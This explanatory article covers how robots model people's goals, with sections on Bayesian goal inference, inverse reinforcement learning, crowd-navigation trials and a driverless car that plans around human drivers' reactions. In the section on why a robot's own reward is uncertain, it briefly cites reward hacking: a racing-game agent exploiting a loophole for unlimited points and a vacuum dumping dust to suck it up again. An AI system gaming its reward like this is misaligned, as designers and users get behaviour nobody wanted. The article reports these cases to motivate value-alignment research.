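# Why robots must model people as agents with goals, and what human-robot interaction shows about learning human values

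## Why a person is not a moving obstacle

Human-robot interaction is the branch of robotics that deals with machines working near people, with them or for them. These machines include cars that share the road with human drivers, arms that hand parts to assembly workers, and household assistants. Such a robot's success depends on the people around it, who have their own goals and react to what it does. A forecast of their movements that ignores goals and reactions will therefore tend to fail just when the robot needs it, for instance when a pedestrian turns towards a doorway or a driver slows down to let someone in.

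Anca Dragan, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, has argued from this that robots need a model of people's minds much as they need a model of physics. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (Dragan, 2017) sets out the mathematics, and her essay *Putting the Human into the AI Equation*, in the collection *Possible Minds* (2019), explains the reasoning in words.

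Theory of mind is psychologists' term for the ability to explain and predict what others do by attributing goals, beliefs and other mental states to them. In *Beyond Theory of Mind in Robotics*, Jung (2026) traces the idea from primate studies in the 1970s, through a famous experiment with children, to a 2002 paper by Brian Scassellati that brought it into robotics. In the experiment, a child watches one character put an object away and leave. A second character then moves the object, and the child has to say where the first will look for it on returning. A child who points to the old place understands that people act on what they believe, even when they are mistaken.

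### Coordination and value alignment

The standard definition of a robot in artificial intelligence consists of states, actions and a reward function. The reward function scores each action in each state, and the robot chooses the actions with the highest total score. Dragan's example is a delivery robot that receives a high reward for reaching its destination and a small penalty for every move, so it has an incentive to take a short route. As Dragan acknowledges, the definition works well for tasks isolated from people, such as software sorting cells into cancerous and benign, or a robot vacuuming the living room while the owner is at work.

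A robot working around people faces two problems. Dragan's "coordination problem" is that people act too, so the robot's actions have to fit with theirs. Her "value-alignment problem" is that the robot's reward function should express what a person wants, but people are bad at writing that down.

Engineers have often handled coordination by treating a person as a moving object. The robot tracks the person's position and velocity and assumes the motion will continue unchanged, as it would for a ball rolling across a flat floor. Dragan wrote in a short piece, *The future of AI needs to have more people in it* (March 2017), that autonomous cars put pedestrians, human-driven vehicles, rolling balls and windblown plastic bags in a single class of obstacles to avoid.

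This simplification can be good enough. A household robot that detects somebody coming down the hall can move aside, wait and go back to its task. But people make decisions that change how they move. A driver changing lanes stops moving sideways once in the new lane. A hand reaching for a cup goes around obstacles and stops at the cup. Somebody walking down a hallway turns right into the bedroom or left into the living room. The rolling-ball forecast is wrong at each of these points, so the robot either keeps clear for no reason or fails to keep clear in time.

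A self-driving car that guards against the worst thing a person might do, instead of forecasting, gets stuck because nearly every move looks too risky, much as robots freeze in crowds. Predicting what people intend and planning around it works better, but it still treats their intentions as fixed before the car moves. At a four-way stop, each driver's next move depends on what the others seem about to do, so a car that waits for everyone else to decide can wait a long time.

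### Interaction as a two-player game

Dragan's paper puts both difficulties into one formal picture, a game with two players. The state x describes the world, the robot and the person. The robot takes actions u_R and the person takes actions u_H. Each has a reward function:

r_R(x, u_R, u_H; θ_R) for the robot

r_H(x, u_R, u_H; θ_H) for the person

The parameters θ_R and θ_H describe what is particular to each player. θ_H might be the object a person is reaching for, or how much a driver values speed relative to a comfortable distance from other cars. A player may not know the other's parameters. R_R and R_H are the players' total rewards over a stretch of time, and each player tries to maximize their own.

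The coordination problem arises because both reward functions depend on both agents' actions. The robot cannot evaluate its plan without some idea of what the person will do, u_H, and the person likewise needs some idea of u_R. The rolling-ball approach in effect drops the person's reward function, r_H, and predicts u_H by extending the person's motion from the last few seconds.

Dragan gives three reasons for not having the robot solve this game. First, the computation is intractable, because each player's best plan depends on the other's. Swamy, Schulz and others who have worked with Dragan describe a regress in which I think about you thinking about me thinking about you. Second, when the two rewards differ, the game will have many equilibria, meaning pairs of plans in which neither player gains by changing plan alone. If a robot and a person reach a narrow door together, there are at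 least two equilibria, one for each order of going through, and a robot that had computed both would still not know which one the person had in mind. Third, people do not make everyday decisions by solving games of this kind. This reason seems the most important, because even if better algorithms eased the computation and a convention picked out an equilibrium, the solution would still predict an actual person's behavior poorly.

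So Dragan and her colleagues replaced the full game with simpler models of the person. The crudest assumes that the person shares the robot's reward and will play their part in the best joint plan. This is never quite true, so the robot makes a new plan whenever the person departs from the old one. Another model treats people as short-sighted collaborators. Someone taking a mug from a robot tends to grip it in whatever way is comfortable at the time, even if they must then twist an arm or change grip to set it down on a shelf. A robot that predicts this can hold the mug so that the comfortable grip also works for the shelf. For driving, where the car and the other driver want different things, the group assumed that the other driver treats the car's plan as fixed and does whatever is best for themselves given that plan.

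### Reading a goal from a few steps

All of these models take the person's reward as known, and usually it is not. What the robot has is behaviour, and to get from behaviour to goals it needs an assumption about how the two connect. The common one is that people are noisily rational: they choose better actions more often than worse ones, without always choosing the best. In symbols,

P(u_H | x, u_R, θ_H) ∝ exp(β · R_H(x, u_R, u_H; θ_H))

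The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Dividing the right-hand side by its sum over all available actions turns it into probabilities. The rationality parameter β sets how closely choices follow reward. Dragan's paper leaves it out, which is the same as setting it to 1.

The robot starts with a belief b(θ_H), a probability for each possible goal, and revises it by Bayes' rule after seeing an action:

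b′(θ_H) ∝ b(θ_H) · P(u_H | x, u_R, θ_H)

For example, a person stands at a counter with a mug to the left and a plate to the right, and wants one of them. A step towards the object they want scores 0, and a step away from it scores −1. The robot sets β = 1 and starts by treating the two objects as equally likely to be the goal.

If the person wants the mug, a left step has weight e⁰ = 1 and a right step has weight e⁻¹, about 0.37. The probability of stepping left is then 1/(1 + 0.37), or 0.73. If the person wants the plate, the probability of stepping left is 0.27. The two goals started out equally likely, so after the person steps left, the belief that the person wants the mug is 0.73/(0.73 + 0.27) = 0.73. After a second left step, it is 0.73²/(0.73² + 0.27²) = 0.88.

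The robot can learn about a person's goal only to the extent that it assumes the goal influences their behaviour. Each left step multiplies the odds in favour of the mug by e^β, about 2.7 here, and each right step divides them by the same factor, so a left step followed by a right step returns the robot's belief to its starting value. At β = 0 the multiplier is 1. The robot then assumes the person steps left half the time whatever they want, and its belief stays at 0.5 even after a thousand steps. At β = 3, a single left step raises it to 0.95.

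*Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026) applies the same update to a robot that cooks alongside a person. The robot starts with an even prior over up to 30 possible meals and assumes the person does not change goal midway. There are several sensible ways to make an omelette, so the robot averages over a collection of them when it calculates how likely an action is under each goal. The paper also points out that pancakes and muffins both begin with mixing batter, so watching someone mix batter does little to show which one they are making, even if the person acts without noise. Likewise, if the mug and the plate both stood on the left, a left step would score 0 under either goal and the belief would not change at any value of β.

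A robot can work better with a person if it acts on a belief about their goal before they have finished moving. Dragan reports an online experiment in which 234 participants worked with a robot avatar on travelling-salesman puzzles, dividing up a set of targets to visit them all as quickly as possible. One version of the robot computed the best joint plan at the start and never changed it. Another recomputed the plan each time the person reached a target, and teams with this robot finished significantly faster. A third inferred which target the person was heading for and replanned before they got there, and it did better still. Both players wanted a short total time, so the experiment is evidence about predicting where a person is going next, but not about what happens when the players' interests conflict.

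### From goals to reward functions

The mug and the plate are just two candidate goals. Inverse reinforcement learning applies the same reasoning to whole reward functions. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and finds, by trial and error, behaviour that earns a lot of it. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) defines the inverse problem as finding the reward that best explains an expert's behaviour in a decision problem where the reward is missing. People do this constantly. In *The Artificial Use of Human Beings*, another *Possible Minds* essay, the cognitive scientist Tom Griffiths gives the example of a co-worker who buys unsalted nuts from a vending machine full of crisps and sweets. We infer that the co-worker was hungry and prefers healthy food.

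A robot that recovers a person's reward, instead of just copying their actions, can apply it to situations that nobody demonstrated. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite Google Maps as the largest published application of this approach. Its engineers fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, and the resulting recommendations improved a measure of global route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

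Rawat and Rust also point out that economists derived the same exponential choice formula from different assumptions. In the economists' models, a person may be choosing perfectly well, but the choices look random because the analyst sees only part of what the person sees. "Noisily rational" can therefore describe the observer's ignorance as well as the person's mistakes. For example, someone who steps right on the way to the mug may be avoiding a puddle that the robot hasn't detected.

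A harder problem for both fields is that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. In the counter example, scores of 10 and 9 would produce the same probabilities as 0 and −1, because only the difference between the scores matters. So would scores of 0 and −2 with β = 0.5. Observing more left and right steps will not show which scores are right. If a robot needs to know how much the person cares about the mug compared with something that never came up at the counter, it has to get that information elsewhere.

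### Why the robot's own reward becomes unknown

Dragan also claims that a robot meant to help someone should be uncertain about its own reward as well as about θ_H.

The reason is that a designer writes a reward formula that seems to capture the task, and a capable optimiser finds behaviour that scores well but that nobody wanted. Dragan mentions a racing game in which an agent found a loophole that gave it unlimited points without winning the race. She also cites Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook example of a vacuum cleaner that is rewarded for the dust it sucks up, so it dumps the dust and sucks it up again. Stronger optimisation makes this worse, since a weak optimiser might never find the loophole.

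A robot helper should have the same reward as the person it helps. In the game's notation, the correct r_R is the person's r_H, and the correct θ_R is a fact about the person that the robot cannot observe directly. The reward formula the designer wrote is then evidence about θ_R, as are the user's actions, corrections and orders. The robot can apply Bayes' rule to all of this evidence, provided it has a model of how people come to correct, give orders or write formulas. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and two colleagues had already formalised this in 2016 as the assistance game, in which human and robot share a reward that only the human knows.

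The argument applies to the people a robot serves. A driverless car should take its objective from its passenger. It still has to predict what the driver in the next lane will do, but it has no reason to adopt that driver's objective. When a robot serves several people who disagree, Dragan does not think the method can settle whose wishes count. She writes that research can supply ways of combining values, but people have to choose among them.

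Learning what someone wants, like coordinating with them, requires a model of how their behaviour arises, because that behaviour is the evidence. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) therefore argues that a meaningful solution to value alignment must combine decision theory for several agents with mathematical models of human cognition.

### Must the model be explicit, and what if it is wrong?

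Jung disputes that robots should start by inferring people's hidden mental states. He argues that a raised hand moving from side to side has no fixed meaning to decode, and that it becomes a greeting when the other person takes it as one. People keep an exchange going and repair it as they go along, often without inferring each other's intentions. Jung does not reject theory of mind, but he expects robotics to stall if the field relies on it. He points to language models, which produce fitting replies by predicting a plausible continuation.

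One of Jung's examples fits his case less well than he suggests. He cites a 2016 driving system by Dorsa Sadigh, Dragan and others as proof that a car can cope with traffic by modelling social dynamics rather than internal states. By Dragan's description, that car predicted other drivers by assuming that they maximise a reward function, which the researchers had learned beforehand through inverse reinforcement learning. The system therefore accounts for mutual influence, as Jung wants, but does so by modelling what other drivers want. His broader question is still a fair one, because a neural network trained on enough human behaviour might predict people well with no separate term for their goals.

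The other worry is that the robot's model of the person may be wrong. Griffiths observes that rational models of people generalise to new situations but are inaccurate, while the mental shortcuts catalogued by psychologists are more accurate but hard to extend to new cases. In the example of the mug on the counter, suppose the robot assumes β = 3 but the person is much more erratic, with β = 0.5. After one left step, the robot's belief that the person wants the mug is 0.95, when the evidence supports only 0.62. Or suppose the person wants the kettle, which stands beside the mug but is missing from the robot's list of possible goals. Every step towards the kettle then makes the robot more confident that the person wants the mug.

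In *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI*, Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019) tested both questions in simulation. A robot car drives in the middle of three lanes, with a simulated human driver behind it and trucks ahead blocking the middle and right lanes. To do well, the robot car must merge left in front of the human, who will make room if it does. One learner assumed that the driver maximises a reward and estimated the weights in that reward. A "black-box" learner fitted a neural network to the driver's behaviour without that assumption. A third learned to drive by trial and error, without any model of the driver.

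When the simulated driver matched the theory-of-mind assumptions exactly, the learner that used them needed the least data and could learn from recordings made in advance. The black-box learner did not improve when trained on such recordings. Fresh data collected while driving helped it only once the researchers also supplied examples of the situations an ideally behaving robot would meet. The exact match favoured the theory-of-mind learner, but that learner still planned usefully after the researchers changed the driver to make the assumptions false. It also generalised better to new situations.

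Part of that robustness was luck. Swamy and colleagues found that the theory-of-mind model predicted the altered driver no better than the network did, but its mistakes happened to work well with a planner that looked only a short way ahead. In an earlier version of their task, wrong predictions mattered even less. The robot came up behind a driver and tried to get them to move over, and nearly any wrong prediction had the driver leaving the lane, which led the robot to the right plan anyway. The researchers redesigned the task so that errors about the robot's influence on the driver would hurt the robot's performance. No human drivers took part in either version.

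## A robot crossing a crowded dining hall

At lunchtime in the Chandler dining hall of the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), people walk between the pizza counter, the buffet and the soda fountain without following set paths. Roboticists there sent a robot through this crowd hundreds of times to test whether it would cross more safely if its plans accounted for how people would react to it.

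*Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes the freezing robot problem and tries to overcome it. A conventional planner forecasts where each person will go, then searches for a path that avoids all the predicted positions. Once the surroundings become complicated enough, it classifies every forward path as unsafe. The robot then stops or makes a long detour, even though people in the same crowd are still getting through.

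### Why better forecasts do not cure it

One possible cause is uncertainty in the robot's forecasts. A forecast that extends a person's current motion becomes less certain the further ahead it goes. If the robot knows someone's sideways speed only to within 0.3 metres per second either way, then in five seconds that person could be anywhere in a band 3 metres wide, and a few such bands cover the floor. Several research groups therefore tried to make the forecasts more precise. Some built more detailed models of how individuals walk. Others fixed the uncertainty at a low level, reasoning that the robot would replan before any error mattered.

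*Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) shows that even perfect forecasts of people's paths would not be enough to get a robot through a dense crowd. A cost function c(f_R, f_1, …, f_n) adds the length of the robot's path, f_R, to penalties for colliding with any of n people, whose paths are f_1, …, f_n. If the forecasts are uncertain, the robot averages this cost over the possible paths. If they are perfect, it picks the f_R with the lowest cost while f_1, …, f_n stay fixed. Each extra person adds a path to avoid, so the lowest available cost never falls, and in a room of fixed size it rises as the floor fills up. Uncertainty makes the problem worse by spreading the penalties over more of the floor.

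This argument is about very crowded rooms, and Trautman accepts that good individual forecasts are enough in many sparse ones. But even two people can block a robot. Suppose they walk side by side down the middle of a passage 2.5 metres wide. Each is 50 centimetres across, with 30 centimetres between them and 60 centimetres between each person and the wall. A robot that needs 90 centimetres can't fit through any of these gaps. The forecast that both people will walk straight on is accurate as long as the robot keeps away. If the robot came forward and each person moved 30 centimetres outwards, the middle gap would be 90 centimetres wide and the robot would fit.

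People make room for each other all the time. In overhead video from a university building in Zurich, Trautman found pedestrians walking abreast towards somebody coming the other way. At first their projected paths left no opening, but when they noticed the other person, they spread out and made one.

### A forecast with the robot in it

The forecast can account for this reaction in two ways. One is to predict what people will do given the robot's path, assuming they will give way to it. This resembles the driving model in which the other driver treats the car's plan as fixed. Trautman rejected this approach for crowds because a robot that expects everyone to clear a path would be obnoxious and possibly dangerous. His interacting Gaussian process model instead treats the robot as one more member of the crowd and forecasts everyone's paths together.

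A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over whole curves, and here each curve is a path through the room over time. The model starts with a separate distribution for each person, based on their tracked positions so far. Paths are less probable the further they are from the most likely one. Recordings of people walking determine how straight and smooth the paths tend to be. The model treats a destination as one more observation, at the end of the path. The robot has the same kind of distribution, over paths that end at its goal.

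The model then multiplies all these separate forecasts together, along with an interaction term ψ:

p(f_R, f_1, …, f_n | z) = (1/Z) · ψ(f_R, f_1, …, f_n) · p(f_R | z_R) · p(f_1 | z_1) ⋯ p(f_n | z_n)

Here z stands for the tracked positions, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The term ψ is itself a product, with one factor for every pair of agents at every future moment:

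1 − α · exp(−d² / 2h²)

In this factor, d is the distance between the two agents at that moment, h sets the safety margin, and α, between 0.9 and 0.99, sets how strongly the model penalizes close encounters. With α = 0.99, the factor is 0.01 when two agents are in the same spot, 0.40 when they are a distance h apart, 0.87 at 2h and 0.99 at 3h. ψ therefore makes a set of paths very improbable if it includes a near-collision, but barely changes the probability of a set in which everyone keeps apart.

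The robot looks for the most probable set of paths and takes the next step along its own path in that set. To find the set, it draws many random paths for each agent, combines them into sets and weights each set by ψ. It repeats this about ten times a second with new positions. The robot's path in the forecast serves as its plan, so there is no separate planning stage.

Gaussian forecasts make it more probable that the robot and the person will cooperate by both moving aside, because the logarithm of a path's probability drops with the square of its distance from the expected path. Suppose a robot and a person approach head-on and have to pass 60 centimetres apart. If only the robot moves aside, the squared distance is 0.6² = 0.36. If each moves 30 centimetres, the total is 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18, which makes the shared manoeuvre more probable. An even split is most probable when the two forecasts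 are equally wide. If the person's forecast is wider than the robot's, the most probable split has the person moving further.

Trautman and Patel (2020), in *Real Time Crowd Navigation from First Principles of Probability Theory*, call this width a person's "flexibility", meaning their willingness to compromise. They object to adding more settings to tune, such as a fixed safety margin, because a value tuned on one crowd makes an unwarranted assumption about how flexible the next crowd will be. But a wide forecast may not mean that a person is willing to compromise. The robot may have little idea where they are heading, and they may still refuse to step aside.

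This is close to the crudest of Dragan's human models, which treats the person as a willing partner in a joint plan. Here too, frequent replanning limits the damage when people do not cooperate. If someone keeps walking toward the robot without yielding, their tracked positions provide increasing evidence against the forecast that they will move aside, and the robot goes around them.

Trautman first tested the model on the Zurich video. He gave the planner the same start and goal as a pedestrian who had walked through the crowd, and in all ten replays it took a shorter path than a planner that assumed no cooperation. But the people in the video were making room for the real pedestrian. The replays could show that the model anticipates a gap, but a live trial was needed to find out whether people would open one for a robot.

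### The Caltech trial

The robot had to travel 6 metres across an area of about 20 square metres, with five to thirty people in the hall. Ceiling cameras tracked the people, and to keep the computation fast enough, the planner accounted for only the five most likely to collide with the robot. Its top speed was 0.3 metres per second, which is slow by human standards. In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues report about three months of testing and around 800 attempted runs, of which 488 make up the data.

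The trial compared four planners with six people who drove the robot by remote control. The noncooperative planner forecast each person's path separately, assumed everyone would follow their most likely path, and planned around them. The basic interacting model used the joint forecast with a single destination for each person. A second version allowed for multiple goals. It had learned from tracking data where patrons tended to linger and how they moved from one food station to the next. It weighted each possible route by how well it explained the person's steps so far, the same kind of update as for the mug and the plate. The reactive planner drove in a straight line at the highest speed it classed as safe.

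The planners' safety scores count a run as "unsafe" if the operator had to make an emergency stop. He stopped the robot when it came within a metre of a wall or a person and neither the robot nor the person seemed to be avoiding a collision. The counts below are therefore of collisions that looked imminent to the operator. The rows run from the thinnest crowds to the densest.

| Crowd density | Noncooperative planner | Basic interacting model | Multiple-goal version |
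|---|---|---|---|
| Thinnest crowds | 0 of 11 | 0 of 32 | 0 of 16 |
| Band 1 | 5 of 19 | 2 of 12 | 2 of 30 |
| Band 2 | 12 of 22 | 1 of 11 | 6 of 28 |
| Band 3 | 12 of 16 | 4 of 10 | 2 of 13 |
| Band 4 | 17 of 21 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 7 |
| Band 5 | 19 of 21 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 9 |
| Band 6 | 7 of 8 | 6 of 7 | 3 of 3 |
| Band 7 | 8 of 8 | 5 of 7 | 2 of 2 |
| All runs | 80 of 126 (63%) | 25 of 89 (28%) | 21 of 108 (19%) |

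The noncooperative planner was unsafe more than half the time once density reached about 0.3 people per square metre, and more than 80 per cent of the time once it reached 0.55. The multiple-goal version was unsafe less than 30 per cent of the time up to a density of 0.65. Above 0.8, where people stand nearly shoulder to shoulder, all three planners failed consistently.

Trautman concludes from the totals that the noncooperative planner was unsafe more than three times as often as the multiple-goal version. The gap appears smaller after adjusting for crowd density, because the planners did not face the same crowds. The basic interacting model made over a third of its runs in the thinnest crowds, where no runs were unsafe, while the noncooperative planner made fewer than a tenth of its runs there. If each interacting planner had faced the noncooperative planner's mix of crowds and kept its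 own failure rate at each density, about 42 per cent of the basic model's runs and 32 per cent of the multiple-goal version's would have been unsafe. These figures are rough, since some of the rates come from only two or three runs, but both are well below the noncooperative planner's 63 per cent.

The noncooperative planner forecast individuals better than the basic interacting model because it allowed for several possible destinations, but it still did worse overall. For this task, expecting people to react mattered more than predicting each of them in detail.

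The layout of the room probably widened the difference. The noncooperative planner often sent the robot creeping along the edge of the test area to avoid the crowd, and the robot did not steer precisely enough to stay off the walls. The interacting planners kept it nearer the middle, away from the walls, where people could make room for it. In a hall with more space at the sides, the same detours might have wasted time without causing an emergency stop.

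The reactive planner froze in dense crowds, hardly moving until the crowd thinned out, and it completed no runs at an average density above 0.55. It stood completely still when it stopped, so people had trouble telling whether it was waiting for them or switched off. The interacting robot kept turning on the spot while it searched for an opening, which made its intentions easier to read, an effect related to legible motion. One patron noticed the turning and deliberately moved around with the robot to stay in front of it.

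The human drivers made 85 runs and needed no emergency stops. Both the thesis and the conference paper describe the multiple-goal planner as comparable to the human drivers at densities near 1 person per square metre, and the journal version, *Robot navigation in dense human crowds* (2015), lowers the figure to 0.8. The planner was comparable in travel time on the runs it completed. The humans were clearly safer, and all five of the planner's runs in the two densest bands were unsafe.

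Trautman himself was the operator who decided when to stop the robot, so the main outcome depends on the judgement of the person who developed the method. He tried to keep conditions the same for every planner and relied on the large number of runs to even out any bias.

### Do people do their share?

The Caltech trial counted emergency stops but did not measure how much of the collision avoidance was done by people rather than the robot. Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues (2026) measured this in *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance*, with 80 participants at the University of Michigan and at LAAS-CNRS, a laboratory in Toulouse. Two people at a time built towers of blocks at small tables around a 3.5-metre square, while a robot drove from table to table, supposedly to monitor their progress. Each pair did the task five times. The robot's controller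 stayed the same, and only its model of the people changed.

In one condition the robot did not perceive the people. In another it assumed they would stand still, and in a third that they would keep their current velocity. The other two models allowed for cooperation. The Human Scene Transformer, a neural network trained on recordings of pedestrians, jointly forecasts everyone's path, including the robot's. CoHAN computes paths for the people and the robot together and assumes both will help avoid a collision.

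The researchers scored the robot's and people's "responsibility" for avoiding collisions. The score is positive when the robot or person moves to prevent an impending collision, zero when no collision is coming or they do nothing about it, and negative when their movement makes the collision more direct. In Michigan the robot averaged 0.03 and the people −0.04, which means the people were slightly uncooperative on average. In Toulouse the robot averaged 0.18 and the people 0.02. The robot did significantly more of the avoiding at both sites.

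This worsened the forecasts of CoHAN, the model that relied most heavily on cooperation. In Michigan, they were off by 1.51 metres on average, worse than the 1.44 metres from assuming people would stand still. In Toulouse, where people cooperated a little, CoHAN's error was 0.95 metres, close to that of the best of the four forecasting models.

Neither cooperative model clearly raised team productivity, the average of the rates at which the person and the robot completed their goals. The robot that ignored people did best on this measure. Across the forecasting models, smaller errors were associated with lower productivity. Stratton and colleagues suggest that the average distance between predicted and actual positions doesn't capture the mistakes that matter. For example, if a forecast underestimates someone's speed, the robot may try to pass in front of them and block their way.

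The productivity measure also favours a robot that doesn't give way, because the robot's own table visits count for half of the score and a robot that never slows down for anyone makes more of them. But participants reported less discomfort with the Human Scene Transformer robot than with either CoHAN or the robot that could not see them, which they found about equally uncomfortable. At both sites people walked faster when the robot took longer paths, and in Toulouse faster and more direct robot motion was associated with more discomfort.

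### What separates the two studies

The cooperative planners may have done well at Caltech and poorly here because the density of people was very different. Both experiments capped the robot at 0.3 metres per second, so top speed does not explain the difference. Two people in a 3.5-metre square come to about 0.16 per square metre, roughly half the density at which the noncooperative planner at Caltech began to fail most of the time. With so few people around, a slow robot that ignored them could probably rely on them to walk round it, so the freezing problem had little chance to appear.

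The participants also had less reason to yield than diners did. A diner who steps aside for a robot loses only a moment, but the block builders had to keep returning to particular tables, and the robot was heading for the same ones. In Michigan, they often reached around the robot to place a block, and it sometimes got stuck beside a table and kept blocking their way. By the fifth round, they may also have learned that the robot was slow and harmless.

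The size of the robot may also matter. The robot in Michigan was a Stretch, which is about 34 centimetres wide and weighs 24.5 kilograms. The robot in Toulouse was a PR2, twice as wide and more than nine times as heavy, and people there yielded more often. Stratton and colleagues suspect that a small robot is easier to ignore, but they cannot separate size from other differences between the sites, such as culture and the younger participants in Michigan. Similarly, the Caltech team's robot was at first just a camera on a single arm, and it was nearly invisible to patrons in crowds above 0.3 people per square metre. So before the trial, the team built it up to the bulk of a human torso and added a sun hat and a tablet for a face.

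The Caltech results support planning for cooperation in a dense, moving crowd, at least when people notice the robot. They cannot show that people did half the work. The later study is good evidence that people in a small shared workspace do less than half the work, and that a model that assumes equal shares will mispredict them. It did not test interacting Gaussian processes, and its crowd was too sparse to show what would happen to a robot that ignored people in a packed dining hall.

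### Planning for a mixed crowd

One response is to work out which pedestrians are cooperating. *Optimal-Horizon Social Robot Navigation in Heterogeneous Crowds* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that uses a neural network to classify each pedestrian as cooperative or not from their recent movements. The robot then keeps a wider margin around uncooperative pedestrians and adjusts how far ahead it plans. The researchers tested the planner in simulations with 20 pedestrians, varying how many reacted to the robot. A standard method that assumes everyone will help avoid collisions reached its goal in 85 per cent of trials when half the pedestrians cooperated and in 66 per cent when none did. The new planner reached its goal in 96 and 88 per cent of trials, respectively. However, it came uncomfortably close to people about twice as often as the most cautious method it was compared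 with.

Simulated pedestrians are a weak test of cooperation because a programmer decides how readily they move aside. Trautman and Patel report that one version of the interacting model had no collisions in a popular crowd simulator but was unsafe in 17 per cent of runs against recordings of real people. Recordings instead understate cooperation, because the people in them cannot react to the robot.

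The robot in *HiCrowd* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) depends less on people making room. It looks for a group already going its way and joins it. A high-level policy, trained by reinforcement learning, picks a point for the robot to aim for, and a conventional short-range controller steers towards that point while avoiding collisions. During training, software sorts nearby pedestrians into groups by position, heading and speed. The policy is rewarded for progress towards the goal and for staying close to a group while matching its speed and direction. The controller still uses the rolling-ball forecast, which causes less trouble when the robot and the people around it are moving the same way.

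The researchers compared the full HiCrowd system with its short-range controller alone, first using recorded pedestrians who did not react to the robot. HiCrowd reached its goal in 88 per cent of trials, against 76 per cent for the controller alone, and took about 22 seconds instead of 41. The controller alone ran out of time in 15 per cent of trials and HiCrowd never did, but HiCrowd collided slightly more often, in 12 per cent of trials against 9. When simulated pedestrians reacted to the robot, both nearly always reached the goal, and HiCrowd was still about a third faster.

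Zhu and colleagues then ran the system without retraining it in a crowded science museum and at Expo 2025 Osaka. In 20 museum trials, often with around ten people in the way, they saw no collisions and no freezing, even when the robot had to cross or move against a stream of visitors. For safety, the robot drove itself only while a supervisor held a handle on top of it, so visitors were making room for a person walking with a robot. At Caltech, an operator followed within a few metres, and Trautman thought the operator's presence had probably affected the crowd. We still don't know how much room either crowd would have made for a robot on its own.

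## A driverless car that needs other drivers to make room

A car joining a busy motorway often has no gap to enter until another driver slows down to make one. A driverless car that only predicts other drivers' paths and keeps clear of them may wait a long time at the end of its lane. In *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (2016), Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues had the car take into account how the other driver would react to its actions.

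Sadigh's car accounts for people's reactions to it, as do the planners that Trautman rejected for crowds, but it predicts those reactions using a learned model of what drivers want. It predicts braking only when braking would suit the driver better than carrying on.

### Predicting the reaction to a plan

The car first needs the driver's reward function. Sadigh's doctoral thesis, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (2017), builds this function as a weighted sum of five features: distance to the edges of the road, distance to the middle of the lane, speed compared with the limit, heading, and closeness to the other car. The weights describe the driver. For example, someone who keeps well away from other cars has a large weight on closeness.

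To learn the weights, Sadigh recorded one person driving in a simulator among automated cars that followed fixed routes. Sadigh then used inverse reinforcement learning to find the weights that made this driving most probable, assuming the driver was noisily rational.

With the weights fixed, the car can predict what the driver will do over the next few moments if the car follows a plan u_R from the current state x⁰:

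u_H*(x⁰, u_R) = arg max over u_H of R_H(x⁰, u_R, u_H)

Here "arg max" means the plan that earns the highest reward. This is the driver's best response. The car then chooses its own plan by looking for the one whose response serves it best:

u_R* = arg max over u_R of R_R(x⁰, u_R, u_H*(x⁰, u_R))

The two optimisations are nested, because the car has to solve the driver's problem before it can score any plan of its own. It carries out the first step of the best-scoring plan, observes what the driver does, and plans again from the new state. Although the learning step assumed some noise in the driver's behaviour, the prediction step assumes none, so the car plans only for the most probable response.

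Suppose a driver is travelling at 30 metres per second and a driverless car in the next lane is trying to merge ahead of them. Let m be how far the car moves over, from 0 for staying put to 1 for a full merge, and let v be the driver's speed. The driver's reward is −(v − 30)² − 10mv, so they like to travel at 30, but speed reduces their reward more the further the car moves over. Their best speed is then 30 − 5m, and a full merge slows them to 25. The car's reward is 3m − m(v − 25), so it gains reward from being in the lane and loses reward for every metre per second above 25 that the driver behind it is travelling.

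If the car treats the driver's speed as fixed at 30, its reward is −2m, so it stays where it is. If it puts the driver's best response into the formula instead, its reward is 5m² − 2m, which is 0 for staying put and 3 for a full merge, so it merges.

Sadigh calls this an underactuated system, an engineering term for a machine with parts that its controls move only indirectly. A crane operator, for example, drives the trolley, and the load swings along on its cable. The car likewise controls its own steering and acceleration, and influences the other driver through them. Physics determines how the crane's load will swing, but the driver's reaction depends on preferences that the car has estimated, perhaps wrongly.

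The software finds a good plan by making small improvements to a poor one, so it needs to know how the driver's response shifts when the car's plan changes slightly. At the driver's best response, the slope of R_H with respect to u_H is zero, and it must still be zero after the car changes its plan. This condition gives

∂u_H*/∂u_R = −[∂²R_H/∂u_H²]⁻¹ · ∂²R_H/∂u_H∂u_R

In the example, the first bracket is −2 and the last term is −10, so the result is −5, meaning that the driver slows by 5 metres per second for a full merge. This formula lets the car plan in close to real time, but the search is only local. The reward 5m² − 2m falls below zero before it rises, so a search that started at m = 0 and tried only small changes would leave the car in its lane.

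### Manoeuvres that nobody programmed

When Sadigh and colleagues ran the planner, the car cut in ahead of a driver, who then braked. It straddled two lanes, which led the driver behind to move into a third. At a four-way stop it reversed slightly, and the other driver went first. The researchers had not programmed any of these manoeuvres as signals. In the model, reversing works because it moves the car further from the other driver's path. This lowers the driver's collision penalty for entering the junction, so going first becomes the driver's best response. Dragan said in Nextgov's *These Robots Act Differently When You're Around* (2016) that the car would not back up on a highway, but that backing up was the right thing to do at a four-way stop.

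The researchers chose the effects the car should have on people. In the control condition, they rewarded the car for avoiding collisions and travelling fast. In the experimental condition, they added a term for the driver's behaviour, such as a penalty on the square of the driver's speed, and the optimiser found a way to produce that behaviour. The car also merged ahead when it was only trying to reach its own goal sooner.

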